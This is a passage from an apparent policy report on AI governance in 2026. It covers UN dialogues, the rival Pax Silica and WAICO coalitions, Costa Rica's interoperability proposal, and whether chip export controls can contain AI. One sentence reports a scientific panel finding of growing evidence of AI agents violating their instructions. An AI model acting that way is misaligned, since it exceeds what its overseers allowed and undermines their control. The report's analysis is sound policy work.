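| Function | Who has to take part | Models from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Experts from rich and poor countries, with access to the companies' information | The IPCC |
| Norms and rules | Every state for a minimum, smaller groups for stricter standards | The UN agencies for aviation and shipping |
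| Access to benefits | Donors, companies and the countries that want the technology | Vaccine funds, and Article IV of the NPT |
| Security | A few powers for restraint and export controls, many more for warnings | The IAEA, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Financial Stability Board |

A scientific body needs broad membership partly because governments that distrust the great powers and the AI companies would discount a report written only by them. But breadth takes time. IPCC assessments go through several rounds of review and appear every six to seven years, and an AI report on that schedule would describe models no longer in use. The Carnegie researchers suggested several smaller panels, like the three that advise governments on the ozone layer, and a register of new research to fill the time between reports. The UN's Scientific Panel reports once a year, which is a compromise between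 breadth and speed.

Only some parts of AI governance require every state to take part. The General Assembly can adopt principles, and the researchers thought governments could report their AI laws to a UN clearing house, much as members of the World Trade Organization report subsidies. They doubted that all states would agree on much more than UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. China and Russia both accepted that text, which opposes using AI for mass surveillance, but it is voluntary and nobody enforces it. Smaller groups would therefore treat the UN standard as a minimum and commit to more. The G7, for example, could check whether countries carry out the code of conduct for AI developers that it published in 2023.

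A body with few members can defeat its own purpose when it sets conditions on access to AI. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, helps poor countries pay for vaccines and leaves their health ministries to run the programmes. The NPT offers help with nuclear energy only to states that accept inspections. The researchers expect AI to end up somewhere between the two. The nuclear conditions held because Washington and Moscow agreed on them, so countries had no other supplier. A government that dislikes American conditions today can download a Chinese model, and strict Western terms might push it towards China.

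Small groups make the most sense for security. Only the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them can restrict their export, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing needs only two parties. Warnings need wider participation, because an incident can start anywhere. The model for a warning body is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in April 2009, during the financial crisis, to look for risks that cross borders.

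### Starting small and growing

The Carnegie researchers' best example of a club that spread its rules is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members wrote standards for national laws and graded countries on them, including non-members. No treaty backs the grades, but banks tend to do less business with blacklisted countries, which gives governments a reason to change their laws. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted the standards. A similar body for AI could rate countries on how well they oversee the technology, and companies might then avoid investing in those with low ratings.

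The precedent is less encouraging about speed, since the Security Council first urged all states to apply the task force's standards in 2005, sixteen years after the G7 founded it. Countries subject to the standards also had little say in them. The first blacklist, in 2000, included Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose ambassador will co-chair the next Global Dialogue.

Bella Wilkinson, a research fellow at Chatham House, applied the argument to AI at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. She called global consensus "a no-go" but thought countries could partially agree on priority issues, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). A coalition would form around one credible method, find a government to champion it, win over companies and laboratories, and then take it to a multilateral body. Wilkinson saw this starting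 to happen in discussions on verification and on hardware built into chips. She thought countries with few resources would join to gain more control over their own affairs, even if they didn't share the other members' values.

She and her institute call this "splintering to scale". Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that the solutions will come from small expert or regional meetings, and that larger gatherings can spread them once somebody has tested them. On this view, ten governments that all want to detect deepfakes can settle on a technical standard without first agreeing about chips, human rights or Taiwan. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave another reason to move quickly when he warned at the Geneva Dialogue in July that AI already advances from quarter to quarter and will soon do so monthly, so governance on a yearly cycle will fall behind.

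Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes two kinds of coalition that are already forming. Some pool computing power and expertise, as in the European Union's plan for AI infrastructure or Brazil's support for 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners. Others work on common rules for a particular problem, such as watermarks for synthetic images or safeguards against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Coalitions appeal especially to middle powers. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) advises these countries to combine their different strengths, since none can become independent in AI alone.

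Pooling computing power will not make these countries equal to the leaders. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach such sums, and that middle powers in a coalition should concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. Coalitions for common rules are more promising, because agreeing on a standard costs far less than building a data centre.

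### The UN's Dialogue of Dialogues

The UN has taken up part of this thinking. In April 2026 its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the Global Dialogue as a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The same article reports that officials stressed it would complement existing initiatives without centralising them. In Geneva the phrase became the title of a ninety-minute session on the last afternoon. Chatham House's August article describes it as a proposal from the meeting for linking AI initiatives, but the UN's *FAQ* describes only the session. It is therefore safer to think of the Dialogue of Dialogues as a possible role for the Global Dialogue than as a new body.

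Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, explained the idea at that session, according to the transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He said that the G7, the G20 and various summits will want a say, and that the UN can be "a reference point" for them. Smaller groups would keep making their own decisions, and everyone would meet once a year to take stock.

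The UN also launched the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub in May 2026, an online collection of projects that governments, companies, universities and charities volunteer on subjects such as training and research. The hub had more than 350 entries by the time of the Geneva meeting, and contributors can post progress updates through 2027, according to UN Cambodia. A ministry that needs help training regulators might find a partner there. But contributors report on their own progress, and the hub cannot make rival projects merge.

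Ryder admitted that the UN has trouble coordinating its own work. The same afternoon, Mariya Gabriel of UNESCO presented a count of 623 projects in which UN bodies help countries build AI skills and institutions. Only 87, about one in seven, involved more than one UN body. Governments and companies have even less reason to coordinate than agencies of the same organisation. The Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, charities and academics concerned with rights online, makes the related criticism in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN has no authority to turn the discussions into action.

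Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica or WAICO. It expects the approach to achieve the most among other countries, which could develop "translation keys" between their different rules.

### Costa Rica's proposal

Costa Rica has suggested what such a key might contain. Its technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the Geneva discussion on safety and interoperability. She told delegates that the world does not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to the transcript in United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She called her plan "minimal viable interoperability", meaning roughly the least that would work. Governments would make progress on five things before the New York Dialogue in May 2027:

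- shared terminology, so that a word such as "incident" means the same in every country's paperwork;
- comparable risk classifications, so that a regulator can match a foreign category with one of its own;
- consistent documentation of what a system does and how its developer tested it;
- incident reports that authorities in other countries can read and use;
- methods of testing in many languages, because models often perform less safely in those with little digital data.

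Countries would keep their own laws and introduce the parts as fast as their institutions allowed. Meanwhile they would prepare for mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's tests, audits and certificates.

Suppose a company in San José sells a program that ranks job applicants, and has customers in Spain and Chile. In Spain, the EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. Suppose Chile has adopted rules modelled on a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and each country requires a file of forty items. Without coordination, the company has to prepare eighty items, although many cover the same facts, such as what data it used, how often the program makes mistakes and who is responsible for them.

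Under Costa Rica's plan, officials would first compare the two lists. If 32 items matched, the company would write 32 common answers and eight more for each country, or 48 in all. The Chilean regulator could use a table of risk classes to see which of its own categories corresponds to "high-risk" in Spain. If a Spanish employer noticed that the program gave lower scores to women returning from maternity leave, the company would file a report that both regulators could read, and Chilean employers could check their own results. Tests in different varieties of Spanish would show whether the program was misreading Chilean applications.

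Matching the lists is the hard part. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the Geneva meeting that officials had compared the G7's code for AI developers with the framework of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and found far more in common than gaps. But when Infosys, an Indian technology company, used an AI tool to try to match national rules, it found that companies may need different evidence for the same word, according to its representative Syed Ahmed. Under the ISO standard, he said, transparency means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's law it means producing logs and similar proof.

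Ahmed's point holds for the company in San José, which would need both a log and an explanation in its file under "transparency", though he slightly overstated the contrast, since the EU's law also requires developers to help customers interpret the results. He concluded that a shared vocabulary is not enough and that somebody has to match the rules requirement by requirement.

Even with a perfect match, the company would need separate approval in each market. The Chilean regulator could read the file prepared for Spain, understand all of it and still reject the program. Mutual recognition requires regulators to trust each other's testers. Gill suggested linking regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision, so that regulators in different countries can share evidence from trials.

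Chatham House thinks the five parts are achievable because they are technical and not overtly political. That is probably true of forms and incident reports but less so of risk classes. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens is unlikely to agree to put such systems in the highest class.

### Small delegations, strong states and gaps

The most practical objection to many overlapping bodies is that small states cannot attend all the meetings. A government with three diplomats in Geneva has to choose among the UN, the summits, its regional organisation and any number of coalitions. Even attending the universal forum can be difficult. Linda Bonyo, who founded the Lawyers Hub in Kenya, told the forum's closing plenary that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to be there, while some others had spent only €200. She also named two people who could not come because they had been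 refused visas. Every additional body would bring more of these expenses and visa problems.

Supporters reply that no state has to attend everything. A small country can join a coalition on child safety and leave chip controls to others, or let a regional organisation speak for it, as ASEAN's members sometimes do. The UN can also pay for some delegates' travel and limit the number of parallel sessions, as it did in Geneva. Emma Theofelus, Namibia's technology minister, asked for a flexible template for national laws, which would save a small ministry from having to follow every debate. These measures would help, but the money-laundering blacklist shows that a government can be held to standards set by a body it never joined.

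Having many bodies also favours states that can choose where to negotiate. A powerful government that cannot get its way in one body can take the matter to another with friendlier members, or found its own. Weaker governments must follow it there or lose their influence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved the 2008 exception for India, so most parties to the NPT had no vote on it. On AI, the United States has founded Pax Silica and China has founded WAICO. The Carnegie researchers warned of this danger and cited cyberspace as a field where discord among major powers led to extreme fragmentation.

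They do not think anyone can eliminate this competition, but they recommend wider participation on some issues to moderate it, and praise Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 summit. Tanner and colleagues report that France did something similar in 2026, when it involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in its AI discussions with leading economies. Supporters of overlapping bodies can add that Washington or Beijing could still ignore a single forum. That is persuasive about the two great powers but less so about medium-sized states, which might put more effort into a universal forum if they had fewer clubs to join.

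The hardest objection to answer is that overlapping bodies still leave some problems that none of them is responsible for. The General Assembly kept military AI out of the Global Dialogue, and the Global Network Initiative found that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Geneva discussions. Diplomats have negotiated separately on autonomous weapons for years without agreeing on a treaty. Responsibility for accidents could also be missing. If the fault in the hiring program came from a model that the San José company had licensed from an American laboratory, European officials might press the laboratory for an answer, but no international body would have the duty to warn other countries whose companies used the same model.

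The Carnegie researchers acknowledge the problem. They want governments to agree early on shared principles, perhaps in a General Assembly declaration, and they want a scientific body to watch for new dangers and warn everyone. Neither the principles nor the body would oblige anyone to act on a warning.

### Where they agree with the universalists

The two camps have similar views on how to deal with gaps. In their plan for the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Camelli and de Mooij also keep the existing bodies and look for ways to coordinate them. The Carnegie researchers see a universal UN as a source of legitimacy and common minimum standards. Both sides want national rules that fit together without becoming identical, so neither has much reason to oppose Costa Rica's plan. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting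 listed among their points of convergence that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Camelli and de Mooij want all governments to negotiate a common framework, so that no country receives a finished set of rules, while Wilkinson would let a few governments test a solution and then bring it to the rest. Whether every government takes part from the start hardly matters for documents and incident reports, because a country loses little by adopting a form that someone else designed. It matters much more if a club of governments grades other countries' laws or decides who may buy advanced chips, because the founders will have strong reasons to keep the terms as they are by the time they invite everyone else to join.

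## How divided AI governance is today

In 2024, the Advisory Body found that 118 states belonged to none of seven AI initiatives. This finding is the usual evidence that AI governance leaves out much of the world, but it is now more than two years old and predates both Pax Silica and WAICO.

### How the Advisory Body reached 118

The Advisory Body chose seven non-UN initiatives that drew governments from more than one region. It counted governments as participants if they had endorsed an initiative's main text or, for the Council of Europe's AI convention, had helped draft it. It did not count governments based on membership in the European Union or the African Union alone.

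| Initiative | States taking part |
|---|---|
| OECD AI principles (2019) | 46 |
| G20 AI principles (2019) | 19 |
| Ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022) | 28 |
| Drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024) | 56 |
| G7 ministers' statement (2023) | 7 |
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | 28 |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 |

Together these lists contain 75 of the UN's 193 members. Only the G7 countries appear on all seven, because no other country could join the G7's statement. More than half of the 75 are included as members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. San Marino is therefore included, while Pakistan, Vietnam and Ethiopia, which together have more than 400 million people, are not. The 118 states on none of the lists are 48 of Africa's 54, 44 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, 25 in Latin America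 and the Caribbean, and Belarus.

This method gives a summit declaration the same weight as a treaty, and a government that sent one official to a drafting session the same weight as the one that ran it. It excludes both regional work, such as ASEAN's guide to AI governance, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state adopted. The 118 are therefore the states outside a set of initiatives started mostly by rich countries. They had endorsed many other AI texts, but few that constrained the leading AI companies.

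### The older bodies since 2024

Some of the seven have merged or lost attention. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France proposed as a place for governments and experts to work on responsible AI, merged with the OECD in July 2024. It began with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Apart from the few middle-income countries already in the OECD, its members from the developing world were one African country, two South American countries and India.

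The G7 followed its 2023 statement with the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. Japan then gathered a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions that support the code, and the OECD collects reports from companies on how they apply it. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in any of their texts at Évian a month later. The leaders talked mainly about supply chains, infrastructure, the protection of children and sharing information on incidents.

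The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among the seven. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though it exempts national security and gives governments some choice over how they apply it to private companies. Nine states and the EU signed on the first day, 5 September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council, and no signatory had ratified it by spring 2025. The United States signed under Joe Biden, so its signature is a poor guide to what the US government would accept now.

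The summits have grown the most, from 28 countries at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 86 in New Delhi. But the texts became easier to sign as more countries signed. According to Nawar, the New Delhi declaration covered a much broader agenda, from digital infrastructure to social inclusion.

The international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, has stayed small. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member. The small membership is less surprising than it would be for a declaration of principles, because testing a frontier model requires scarce staff and the developer's cooperation.

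### Who is in which coalition

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories (24 states and the EU), according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The founders were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE joined during the next six months. Nine more states and the EU joined in June, and Italy signed at the end of July. A 26th signatory had joined by November, which would change the count below by at most one state.

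The EU makes the total hard to count. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced a signature on behalf of the whole Union, but only Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden had also signed for themselves. The other 21 member states, including France, Poland and Ireland, are in Pax Silica only through the Commission's signature. The table gives both counts because the Advisory Body would have left these states out, while Washington would probably treat them as partners.

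According to Fudan University, eight more states, including Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, joined WAICO's 29 founders at the end of July. That makes 37, but China's foreign ministry counts 38 founding states. This report uses the ministry's figure.

The two coalitions include 24 and 38 states. Kazakhstan is in both, so 61 states belong to at least one coalition and 132 belong to neither.

| Group of UN members | Counting only states that signed themselves | Counting all 27 EU members as in Pax Silica |
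|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | 23 | 44 |
| WAICO only | 37 | 37 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 132 | 111 |
| Neither, but in at least one of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives | 35–49 | 14–28 |
| Neither, and in none of the seven | 83–97 | 83–97 |

The last two rows are ranges because published accounts of the signings name some WAICO members and give others only by region. Twenty of the 38 members are identifiable by name, and 14 of those were among the Advisory Body's 118. At least four of the ten unnamed African founders must also have been among the 118, because only six African states were in any of the seven initiatives. Qatar, El Salvador and Panama were among the 118 and have since joined Pax Silica. In total, between 21 and 35 of the 118 have since joined a coalition.

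The number of states outside all the AI governance initiatives counted here has fallen from 118 to between 83 and 97, mostly because states joined WAICO. The number is even lower if some of the remaining states endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which seems likely given that 86 countries did.

Some countries' positions are unexpected. Canada and France took part in all seven of the older initiatives but had not signed Pax Silica in their own names by August. Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland are also in neither coalition, though they would not usually be described as excluded. Saint Kitts and Nevis, whose ambassador will co-chair the New York Dialogue, is in neither coalition and none of the seven initiatives. It recognises Taiwan, which makes membership of a Chinese-run organisation unlikely. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and AI in 2024 and joined China's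 organisation less than two years later.

### A crowd or a split

"Split" can mean unequal classes under one set of rules, members against outsiders, or rival blocs, and the count differs for each.

None of these bodies has created legal classes of states, so the inequality between countries is still one of resources. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites a directory that lists more than 4,400 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in second-placed China, although private figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. Joining WAICO or Pax Silica does not directly change these differences.

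A division between members and outsiders is much easier to find, since between 83 and 97 states are outside both coalitions and all seven older initiatives. Most are in Africa, the Pacific, the Caribbean and the poorer parts of Asia. The word "excluded" describes their position in relation to Pax Silica better than WAICO. Beijing says any country may join WAICO, so those that stay out have either decided against it or not yet acted. Washington chooses its partners in Pax Silica, and a small state without minerals, ports or chip factories has little to attract an invitation.

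Counting members also overstates what countries gain by joining. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, write that it is not difficult to put developing countries on a list of signatories. They consider a government included when it can evaluate a model, regulate what its ministries buy, build datasets in its own languages and obtain computing power. They write that the basis of inclusive governance is "not seats at the table but capability provision". By that standard, the fall in the number of outsiders from 118 has achieved rather little so far. Sudan and Laos have become members, but it is hard to believe that either government can now test a model it could not test in June.

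The evidence for rival blocs is mixed. Only one state is confirmed in both coalitions, whereas about five would be expected if 24 and 38 states had joined at random. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country is in WAICO. The richest democracies are on one side, and Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus are on the other.

Governments could end up in separate groups without hostile intentions because the groups appeal to different kinds of countries. Pax Silica recruits countries that make chips, refine minerals or have money to invest, while WAICO offers training and access to countries that lack them. Few countries fit both descriptions. Kazakhstan does, because it has uranium but is short of computing power, and it joined both groups.

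The older bodies also have members from both coalitions. Brazil and Serbia follow the OECD's AI principles, belong to the Global Partnership, and were among WAICO's founders. China endorsed the Bletchley text, and Indonesia endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts before it signed in Shanghai. New bodies continue to mix the two coalitions. According to Tanner and colleagues, a commission that the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July includes the leaders of Singapore, Kazakhstan and Togo, which between them belong to both coalitions, and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic.

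In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The text called for wider access to the technology for developing countries and opposed its monopolisation by a few companies and states, and Western governments objected particularly to the passages on sharing technology, according to CNews, a Russian technology site that relies largely on a Russian diplomat's account. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

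This vote looks more like a split than anything in the membership lists. Yet the 79 in favour were more than twice WAICO's membership, so at least half of Russia's support came from states outside WAICO. The 42 that abstained were unwilling to side with either camp. The vote suggests a division over who gets the technology, along the old line between rich and poor countries. Moscow and Beijing did not create that division, though they can use it.

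Nawar sees three regulatory blocs forming instead: a strict European one, a flexible American one and a looser one in the global South. The table does not support the third, since developing countries appear in every row. Cai and Guan, who might be expected to welcome a southern bloc with its institutions in Shanghai, also think one is unlikely soon. They sort developing countries into four types by capability and priorities. India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies want control over their own technology. Most African Union members put development first. ASEAN's members balance outside rules against one another, and small island states mostly adopt templates from UNESCO or a regional organisation. Governments with such different aims might cooperate on cheaper computing or on data in local languages, but perhaps on little else.

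At the end of 2026, AI governance is best described as many bodies, with two coalitions growing apart among them. Most states are in neither coalition, and most of the older bodies still have members from both.

### What would harden the division

Even if the membership lists barely change over the next year, governments would be more divided if belonging to one body began to exclude them from another. So far the only such demand is in the State Department's draft letter of August 2026. If the department sent the letter in final form, or added its condition to the Pax Silica declaration, governments would have to choose a side when they joined a coalition. A matching condition from Beijing would complete the division.

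Beijing has done the opposite so far. It invited the European Commission to join WAICO, and the Commission informed national experts of the proposal, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join as well, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risked little with these invitations, since it can hardly have expected Washington to accept, and they make the American position look like the closed one. The EU's answer matters because joining both coalitions would make the State Department's condition almost impossible to enforce, while refusing because of the condition would show that it works.

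Withdrawals would be the clearest sign of a deepening split. Kazakhstan is the obvious candidate to leave WAICO, though a government can also leave quietly by not ratifying the agreement or not sending anyone to meetings. If Washington admitted Uzbekistan to Pax Silica without asking it to leave WAICO, the draft letter would have had little practical effect. It would be more serious if Brazil or Serbia left the OECD's partnership, or if Western members pushed them out, because the two sides still meet routinely in the older bodies.

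Pax Silica's members could also make it more restrictive themselves. The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November defined sensitive technologies as those whose theft or transfer to hostile actors would give "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage", as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). But each government still enforces its own "respective policies", according to the text Tulsa Today reprinted. If all ten adopted a single list of controlled goods and promised not to sell them to named countries, the declaration would become something like Co-Com.

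Singapore still needs an American export licence for advanced chips despite the agreements it has signed, so for now membership has little effect on what a country can buy. If the Commerce Department began to exempt Pax Silica members and refuse licences to WAICO members, the 37 states in the second row of the table would be in a lower class in practice, even without a treaty.

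## Whether AI can be contained as nuclear material was

Refusing chips to WAICO members would put them in a lower class only while it kept them from getting advanced AI. How long it could do so depends on whether AI needs anything as scarce and easy to track as uranium or plutonium. If it does not, a coalition cannot keep its lead for long by withholding technology, and any limit on frontier models will eventually need the consent of nearly every state.

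Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in a Chatham House comment, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, that AI is essentially software and would be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain". Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn took a similar view in AI Frontiers two years later. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel needs to control something that others cannot get elsewhere. People who want governments to control compute reply that AI depends on such a thing, advanced chips, which are scarce, physical and traceable.

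### Plutonium and software

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, with no substitute | Advanced chips, which better methods can partly replace |
| Visible plant | Hard to spot in some cases, but secret work leaves traces | Easy to spot, but hard to tell what it is computing |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
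| Ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most of the machines and models |
| Civilian use | Under 10 per cent of the world's energy | More than a billion people a week |
| Agreement on the danger | Strong since 1945 | Growing among scientists, weak among governments |

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material should alarm them. Nobody can give such a figure for AI with much confidence. Belfield would start monitoring at 10^26 calculations, but Chinese companies have trained strong models with far less. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, a seventeenth of that threshold. On Epoch's index of general capability, it scored about as well as Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six months earlier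 after using perhaps 86 times as much computing. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Moonshot used only about an eighth as much computing.

Large data centres are easier to find than some nuclear plants. Iran put an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But inspectors can learn much more inside a nuclear plant than inside a data centre. Afina and Lewis point out that uranium and plutonium leave measurable signatures, so routine inspections can detect tiny traces of secret work. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and even Belfield's cryptographic puzzles would show only that its chips were busy. Companies can also spread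 one job across several linked sites.

Nuclear weapons and AI models differ most as finished products. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it almost for free, whereas a thief who steals a bomb has only one. A developer who publishes a model cannot recall it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs, but no government could do the same with a published model. The difference matters somewhat less because a copy needs chips to run on and each release gives away only one model. The companies with the newest models usually don't release them.

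Governments own every nuclear weapon, and the non-proliferation treaty makes each state answerable for the nuclear material on its territory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of AI computing power rose rapidly between 2019 and 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Horowitz and Kahn think private ownership makes AI harder to contain, because companies profit from making their models widely available. Private ownership could also help a regulator, because a company that has spent $7 billion on hardware, as xAI did for Colossus, cannot easily move or hide it.

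The more widely civilians use a technology, the more a country gives up by accepting limits on it. Most countries could accept strict rules on nuclear trade without giving up much, since nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A government that could not import AI chips would lose services that its hospitals, banks and schools want, so it would have a much stronger reason to try to evade the rules.

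Washington and Moscow both feared nuclear war, and everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. That claim is weaker now. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel, whose members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, warned that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also found growing evidence of AI agents that violate their instructions. But the members' governments have not acted as if they shared the alarm. The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

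Horowitz and Kahn also note that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with its quality. They use this difference to argue against the nuclear comparison, but it also lowers the standard for a restrictive AI regime. A nuclear regime fails whenever another state gets a bomb, but an AI regime could still achieve something if everyone had last year's models and only a few had the newest ones.

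### Who has the chips

There is good evidence that the most advanced chips are scarce, which supports the argument that AI can be contained by controlling them. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and America's Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn accept this but call the scarcity temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop their own versions.

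The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, which points the same way. UN News (2026) calls these estimates recent, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the same two shares and may well be their source. If so, the figures were more than a year old when the Panel published them, and the 500 machines are a dataset of systems from 2019 to 2025 rather than a ranking of today's largest.

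They also count machines by country, although a company in one country can rent machines in another. Singh's Business Standard article *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, based on a Nikkei Asia report, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute expects computing rented abroad to make up a quarter of China's total AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. A count of the machines on China's soil would then noticeably understate its capacity.

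### Renting what one may not buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it also banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly cover renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

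A bomb-maker needs the uranium itself, but an AI developer needs only the results of a chip's calculations, which can be sent by cable from another country. A customs officer could therefore account for every chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, without learning that a company in Hangzhou was using them all.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department under the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers that set their access to advanced chips, and put export controls on the weights (trained parameters) of some models. No other AI measure has come as close to dividing states into legal classes. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

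Smuggling continued alongside renting. Horowitz and Kahn cited reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China in mid-2025. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). By November 2026 the department faced criticism for not having put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, a slower response than an inspector would expect if a shipment of plutonium were suspected missing.

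Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that month that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American law bars from export to China. Michael Kratsios of the White House had made a similar allegation about Moonshot. Neither claim has been independently confirmed. If the claims are true, export controls have raised the cost of training in China but not kept the chips from Chinese developers.

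On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect a rule meant to close the rental route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked sites count as one data centre. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

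The set amount equals the full computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 calculations, but a little over seven months to complete the number Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5. The threshold would therefore rule out the largest training runs but not one like Kimi K2.5's, which produced a leading open-weight model less than a year before the rule.

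The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Washington has tightened its controls on hardware while dropping a control on model weights that it had never enforced. That is probably realistic, since border officials can stop a shipment of servers but not a download.

### How far behind the open models are

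Even countries with no AI laboratory can get open-weight models, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones is a fair measure of how long a capability can be kept from those countries. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines a lag of four months as a new open model scoring about as well as the best closed model of four months earlier. The best closed model available when the open model is released may be well ahead of both.

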